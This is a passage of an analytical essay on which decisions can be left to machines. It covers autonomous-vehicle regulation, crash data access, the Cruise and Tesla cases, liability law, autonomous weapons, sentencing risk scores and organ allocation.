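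Regulators who test a car's behaviour can also set priorities and ask about its design. Under the EU regulation, as under Germany's rules, a car facing an unavoidable risk to human life must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The EU regulation also bars the car from putting the people inside it above those outside. A European Commission (2021) draft would also have required makers to outline their software architecture and show how they determined the system's "logic". An authority could use such documents to decide which scenarios to test. For example, if the planner heavily discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, officials should test it with a child running into the road.

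### The American approach

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before sale. The standards don't cover how well an automated system drives. States can impose their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless services.

American officials supported the UN's work on the global regulation, and NHTSA asked for public comments on it in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to inform possible domestic action. In October 2026 NHTSA gave the UN working group a list of potential chapters for guidance, including safety cases, roadworks and data reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Companies will not have to write a safety case unless such guidance becomes a binding rule.

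### What the recorder stores and who may see it

Ordinary cars already have event data recorders, which typically store speed and braking data from about the last five seconds before a crash. An automated car also needs to record whether a person or the system was driving. Under the older UN regulation on motorway lane keeping, the recorder logs each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes a timestamp and the software version.

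A proposed amendment to Global Technical Regulation 26 would require cars to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Uber's test car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so such a recording would have covered the whole failure.

Investigators can't explain an individual decision from the recorder alone. Its images can show that a cyclist was visible, but not whether the software recognised her or which other paths the planner rejected. To find that out, they would need the software's internal logs or would have to rerun the same version on the full sensor data.

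Nor does an injured person automatically get to see what it stores. Access depends on the country:

- **United States:** A federal law of 2015 gives ownership of the data in an event data recorder to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions for purposes such as safety investigations. A robotaxi usually belongs to the company that runs it, so the company controls the evidence about its own crash.
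- **European Union:** EU vehicle law lets national authorities use data from event data recorders for accident research, in a form that doesn't identify the car or its owner. This helps to make roads safer but is little use to one injured cyclist. She may have better luck with her data protection rights.
- **Germany:** The owner of a car with a highly automated driving function must arrange for others to receive the recorder's data if they need it for a legal claim after an accident.
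- **Britain:** Independent inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame and must publish their findings. An injured person will be able to read the report, though the inspectors' recommendations won't bind anyone.

Germany's approach is the most useful to the injured person, because she doesn't have to wait for an official to decide to investigate her crash. But the recorder it requires mainly shows who was driving and whether the system failed, so she may still need the company's other data.

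### The Cruise crash

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a junction in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped on top of her. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

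Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to get out of the traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software failed to recognise that she was under the car. This explanation was specific enough for engineers to act on. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded to collisions.

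By then, Cruise had given regulators a misleading account. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably stopped some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Its press statement said the car had "braked aggressively" to reduce the impact.

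The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff.

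Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. It reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

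Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that employees had set out to deceive them. Regulators still got a false picture, because they depended on the company to choose what to mention. An accurate account that ended at the first impact would have made the car look almost blameless.

A regulator with direct access to the recording wouldn't have had to rely on Cruise's summary. The European Transport Safety Council's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* proposes an EU agency that would collect data, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings. About 20,000 people a year die on Europe's roads, far more than in the other forms of transport the council considers.

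### Who pays, and what the injured person must prove

Someone hit by a driverless car may have to explain the crash herself to win compensation. How much she has to explain depends on the country's law.

Britain requires the least of injured people. Under its 2018 law on automated vehicles, the car's insurer must compensate people injured in an accident that the car caused while driving itself. They don't have to find a fault in the software, though they may get less if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

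Britain's 2024 act adds an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to regulators for how the vehicle behaves when it drives itself. Regulators can penalise the company or withdraw its authorisation, while the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove. Quick compensation may settle a case before anyone learns what went wrong, so the inspectors' reports will matter more in Britain than in a country where injured people have to go to court.

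In the United States, an injured person who sues the manufacturer usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Many states expect her to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. That description is a counterfactual explanation, and she may have to pay experts to produce it. She can demand documents and data from the company, but she first needs a lawyer willing to take the case.

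A trial in Miami in 2025 showed how hard it can be to get that data. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately.

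The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was to blame. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Because Autopilot assists a human driver, the case doesn't settle how a jury would divide responsibility if no human had been driving.

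Phil Koopman and the law professor William Widen want courts to hold the "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one, with the manufacturer paying when the computer breaches that duty. The cyclist would only have to show that a careful driver would have stopped, and wouldn't need to find the fault in a neural network. This is fairer to her than asking her for an alternative design, but it might not reveal why the car failed.

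The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with opacity more directly. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. For a cyclist injured by such a car, a claim could go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a witness who saw her lying in the road well ahead of the car.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
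3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If the company complies but the evidence is still too technically complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. She must still show that what she wants the court to presume is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to disprove the presumption.

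Complexity alone therefore doesn't win her case, but manufacturers can no longer rely on it as a defence, which gives them a reason to build systems whose decisions they can explain. Judges will still need experts who can test whether a company's explanation matches how the system reached its decision. Cars put on the market before the deadline stay under the old directive, which has neither the disclosure duty nor these presumptions.

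### Is anyone responsible?

Compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the maker of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do in every new situation. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame the maker for behaviour the maker couldn't predict, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

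The argument is somewhat persuasive in the Cruise case. No engineer decided that the car should drag a woman along a street, and the people who wrote the instruction to pull over after a side impact probably meant to keep the car from blocking traffic.

Sven Nyholm replies that such a car doesn't act independently of people, who set the goals it pursues, monitor it, and can change or withdraw it. They can be responsible for what it does without predicting each manoeuvre, much as a manager can be responsible for a team's work. The reply is convincing when the maker could foresee the kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee the particular crash. Anyone designing a car to move after a collision could foresee that a person might be underneath it.

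Nyholm's reply is less convincing when a company tested its cars carefully and no reasonable engineer would have expected the fault. John Danaher calls the result a "retribution gap", because people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment. Similar cases happen without AI, for instance when a well-maintained lorry's brakes fail because of an undetectable flaw in the metal.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that culpability is only one of several parts of responsibility. Another is the duty to account for what happened, which a company can fulfil even if it did nothing wrong. A company can therefore owe a family an explanation of a fatal fault even if no engineer deserves to go to prison.

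*Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that European lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and should also decide who is criminally liable when a malfunctioning car causes serious harm. Prosecutors may struggle to tie such a malfunction to one person's wrongdoing, but they can usually identify who gave a false explanation. The federal charge against Cruise concerned its report to NHTSA, not the woman's injuries. Britain's 2024 act likewise makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

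## Which decisions can be left to a machine?

A machine can reasonably decide alone when waiting for a person would do more harm than the machine's mistakes, as long as people have measured those mistakes and decided in advance what the machine should aim for. By this test, a machine can decide alone whether to defibrillate a patient, but not how to sentence a criminal. Some philosophers reject the test for the gravest decisions. They think, for example, that only a person should decide to kill someone in war, however accurate machines become.

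### Six questions to ask about a decision

Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, complained that nobody had a framework for choosing which decisions to delegate to algorithms. Engineers, doctors and governments have since published many. Their labels and scores differ, but most of them ask some of these questions:

1. Is there time for a person to review the decision?
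2. Can anyone undo a mistake?
3. How narrow is the task?
4. Can people measure the machine's errors?
5. Is there a safe fallback if the machine fails or is unsure?
6. Does the right answer depend on values that people dispute?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, compares how long a decision can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it. If the decision can't wait for that review, nobody can approve each action, and the only choice is whether to automate it at all. The paper ranks reversibility above every other criterion because an error that someone can undo causes only a limited loss.

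Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) show in *Intelligent AI Delegation* why measurement and values matter. A person can check a delegated mathematical proof without trusting the machine, whereas checking open-ended research takes a lot of expensive human work. When success is a matter of preference, as in designing a logo, a person has to specify what counts as good, and this is much more important when choosing who gets a liver transplant.

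*When Not to Automate* (2026) scores a role's fallback from 0 to 1, with higher scores for riskier roles. A role that has no manual backup and can stop for only an hour scores about 0.84, while one that has a backup and can stop for two days scores 0.15. A driverless car's fallback also varies, since the car can usually stop safely on a quiet street but not in the fast lane of a freeway.

Canada's federal government applies such criteria to its own decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts them into four levels by their effects, from brief and reversible to permanent. The 2023 text allowed software to decide alone at the two lower levels but required a person to make the final decision at the two higher ones. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and human involvement still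 increases with the level.

The scoring in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* can understate risk. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the effects on people carry at most 52 points, or 31% of the total, and the third level starts at 51%. A decision with severe, irreversible effects could therefore stay at a level where software decides alone, if the system scored low on everything else. Officials who don't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer.

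Medical schemes mostly sort decisions by how much harm an error could do. *From Algorithm to Bedside* puts autonomous prescribing in a "red zone" that doctors should avoid without formal evidence and governance. Utah's pilot would fall in that zone if doctors stopped approving renewals. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* reserves its highest risk tier for direct or time-critical actions. A defibrillator's shock is both, but it is also the decision for which waiting does the most harm, so severity alone can't show whether a person should step in. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing schemes don't clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous.

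### Weighing error against delay

One way to fill that gap is to compare harms. Letting the machine decide alone is better when:

machine's expected harm < reviewed decision's expected harm + harm of delay

Suppose a machine's decisions harm 2 patients in every 1,000. Having a person review each decision reduces that to 1, but the delay harms another 5. The machine should then act alone, because review would raise the total harmed from 2 to 6. If the delay harms nobody, a person should review the decisions.

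The better choice changes when delay harms 1 patient in 1,000. If a hospital hired enough night staff to reduce the number harmed by delay from 5 in 1,000 to 0.5, review would again be the better choice, with 1.5 patients in 1,000 harmed overall against 2 with the machine. A hospital should therefore find out whether it could make review faster before it hands over a decision because review is slow.

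The figure for reviewed decisions has to come from testing people and the machine together, since reviewers accept many of a machine's mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how much to check based on how accurate they believe the AI is, while the quality of the result depends on how accurate it really is. If the hospital's staff overestimate the machine's accuracy, review might reduce the harm only from 2 to 1.9 and still cause the full delay.

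Uncertainty about the machine matters most when its error rate could be very high. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 2 per 1,000 and a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it 50:

expected harm = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per 1,000

This is more than 6 per 1,000, so a person should review the machine's decisions, although the machine is probably the better choice. Testing can settle the question, but it takes many cases. By the same calculation as for road deaths, the hospital would need 500 cases without harm to be 95% confident that the machine's rate is below 6 per 1,000. A machine with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 would have a 63% chance of harming someone in those 500 cases, so a short trial would often lead the hospital to reject a machine that meets the standard.

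An average harm rate can also obscure differences between groups. Suppose both of the machine's errors in every 1,000 cases fall on a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. That group's rate is 20 per 1,000, and everyone else's is zero. If review and its delay would result in the same rate of harm for all patients, 6 per 1,000, only this group would be better off with review. Reviewing only the group's cases would reduce the total harm from 2 per 1,000 patients to 0.6. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends human approval of each decision for vulnerable people and looser monitoring elsewhere. But then only the vulnerable patients have to wait, so the hospital should also try to correct the machine.

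A single figure for harm combines two kinds of mistake. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, separate them:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability that something really is wrong. In this invented example, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1:

| | Machine | Person |
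|---|---|---|
| Misses a real failure | 2% | 10% |
| Raises a false alarm | 5% | 1% |
| Cost per 1,000 checks with 10 real failures | 69.5 | 109.9 |
| Cost per 1,000 checks with 1 real failure | 52.0 | 20.0 |

The machine does better than the person when failures are fairly common but worse when they are rare, because its false alarms then outweigh the failures it catches. A hospital that copies another's automated system may therefore get worse results just because its patients are healthier.

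The best decision-maker can change within seconds. If an engine fails during takeoff, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed and take off if it is above it. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is genuine and act. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calculated the expected loss and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate. Displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would spare pilots from interpreting the alert, but in experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with a transfer of authority to the computer.

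### Killing in war

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. The comparison of harms would favour them if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but many opponents think this is the wrong comparison. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that morality, dignity and law rule out letting an automated system decide to take a human life. ICRC's *autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) discusses a version of this argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, which draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object.

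The argument against letting machines kill starts from the claim that killing is so serious that whoever does it should understand the value of a life and be able to hold back. A machine does not understand that value and attacks whatever fits its criteria. It therefore treats its victim as an object, even if the victim is an enemy soldier whom the law of war allows people to shoot. The legal scholar Christof Heyns called this "death by algorithm", as Closer To Truth's *non conscious on conscious violence* reports.

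*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* puts this argument ahead of the more common one that machines can't distinguish civilians from fighters. Better technology could overcome that objection, which would also allow machines to kill any number of soldiers.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could spare more civilians than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. Russia, which opposes new restrictions on these weapons, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that they could significantly reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

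Suppose soldiers wrongly killed 10 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and machines killed 5. Anyone who rejected the machines would have to argue that having a human decide is worth five more deaths, even though the civilians who died had dignity too. But real figures would be very hard to get, because armies control most of the evidence about their own attacks. A weapon that did well in tests might also do much worse in battle, where an enemy would try to fool it.

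Critics also doubt that the dignity argument fits ordinary warfare, in which an artillery crew may kill people it never sees. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, points out that such arguments rely on moral rights for combatants that the existing law of war doesn't give them. Sharkey (2018) notes that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that many weapons will be able to work either autonomously or by remote control, so outsiders often won't know whether a machine decided. A violation would then be hard to detect, but it would still be wrong, just as it is wrong for a judge to take a bribe in secret.

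Despite these objections, one can still argue more narrowly that a person should deliberate about each attack and answer for it, even if nobody can deliberate about each victim. This would still allow defences such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. More than 30 countries use human-supervised autonomous weapons of this kind, according to Lawfare. These weapons have seconds to react and usually target missiles, not people. The narrower argument doesn't rule out driverless cars either, since their makers don't aim at anyone and deaths are an unwanted side effect of driving. It would count against a car that selected its victims by age, which Germany already forbids.

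In September 2026, governments in a UN expert group agreed on some elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons, including human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The group's chair described the purpose of human control as ensuring compliance with international law. A country could therefore argue that a weapon that complied better than soldiers do needed less control, but someone who objected to such weapons on grounds of dignity would reject that argument.

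On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to draw up a possible accord on "killer robots" by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Three days later, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

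### Criminal sentencing

A prison sentence can ruin a life, but a judge has time to think before imposing one. The best reason to use a machine for sentencing is that a published formula would treat similar cases the same way, whereas two judges can give very different sentences for the same crime.

Courts already use software in a limited way. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts future arrests, but could not let it determine whether or how long to imprison someone. The preamble to the EU's AI Act treats AI as a possible aid to judges but reserves the final decision for people.

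A criminal sentence has several aims, including punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and protecting the public, but a risk score addresses only the last. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for some offenders. The scores counted youth against offenders because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges often gave them lighter sentences anyway, in line with the common view that youth makes an offender less blameworthy. They detected no reduction in crime or imprisonment from the scores. In their simulations, following the software strictly would have brought some benefits but put more young people in prison.

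No one can measure most of the errors in release and sentencing decisions. A court can find out whether someone it released committed another crime, but not what someone it imprisoned would have done if released. Data also cannot show whether a five-year sentence was just.

Even measurable errors raise disputes about fairness. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants in Florida who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of the white ones. The system's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows:

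| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and would reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people who wouldn't reoffend but get a high-risk rating | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who wouldn't reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't make both measures equal across the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that question can't be settled through better engineering.

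The argument for human deliberation is stronger in court than in war. A defendant can speak to the judge and may change the judge's mind, and the court considers one person at a time. Busy judges may deliberate very little, but courts can usually fix that by giving them more time. A standard speeding fine is a better candidate for automation, because the law sets the amount, the facts are simple and a mistaken fine can be refunded.

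### Where the criteria conflict

The table applies the criteria to six decisions. The last column is a judgment about what they support.

| Decision | Time for review? | Fallback | Can people measure errors? | Disputed values? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | No | Little or none | Injuries yes, deaths not yet | Some, which people can settle in advance | Machine |
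| Defibrillation | Almost none | Compressions and another analysis | Yes | Few | Machine |
| Prescription renewal | Usually | A doctor | Partly, since missed symptoms are hard to spot | Few | Doctor, until the evidence is good |
| Refusal of treatment cover | Usually | Approve it or ask a doctor | Partly, since few patients appeal | Yes | Machine may approve; only a person may refuse |
| Organ allocation | Hours | Offer the organ to the next patient | Survival yes, fairness no | Yes | Published formula, with human review of exceptions |
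| Sentencing | Yes | A judge | Mostly no | Yes | Judge |

Emergency braking leaves too little time for a person to decide, even though its consequences can be irreversible. A rule that people must make every irreversible decision would forbid automatic braking and so cause the injuries the rule was meant to prevent. The decision therefore has to be left to the machine, but people should demand better evidence that the system works before it is released, since nobody can correct its mistakes afterwards.

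Defibrillation involves the same conflict, but the evidence is better. During chest compressions, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 3–4% for each minute without a shock, so consulting a remote cardiologist for two minutes would lower it by about 6–8%. The defibrillator missed only about 5% of shockable rhythms in real arrests, so even a perfect cardiologist who took two minutes would probably do more harm than good.

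The harm of delaying a prescription renewal depends on the drug and how much of it the patient has left. A patient who will run out of heart medicine on a Saturday night may be in more danger from waiting than from an automatic renewal. Utah's system could automatically supply a few days' medicine and leave the full renewal to a doctor. That would limit the harm from both delay and a missed symptom.

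Decisions about treatment cover can also be split, in this case by outcome. Patients with cancer may suffer if an insurer takes weeks to review a claim, which is a reason to automate. But a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Software can therefore approve claims at once and pass the rest to a doctor, as California's law allows. This works only if the doctor properly examines those claims and the insurer doesn't set the software to approve almost nothing.

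Organ allocation is harder because the two criteria that favour human involvement conflict with equal treatment. The choice depends on disputed values and nobody can reverse a transplant, which are reasons for a doctor to decide each case. But every doctor wants the best for their own patient, and each exception takes a liver away from someone else. Human judgment is better used to write the formula, check its results and hear appeals. In the United States, a national board of transplant specialists reviews requests to give particular liver patients higher priority than their scores would, a route Sarah Meredith did not have in the UK.

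A formula is easier to justify for allocating organs than for setting prison sentences, even though both decisions depend on disputed values. Patients compete for the same livers, so someone has to rank them by a common standard, but a judge can show mercy to one defendant without lengthening another's sentence.
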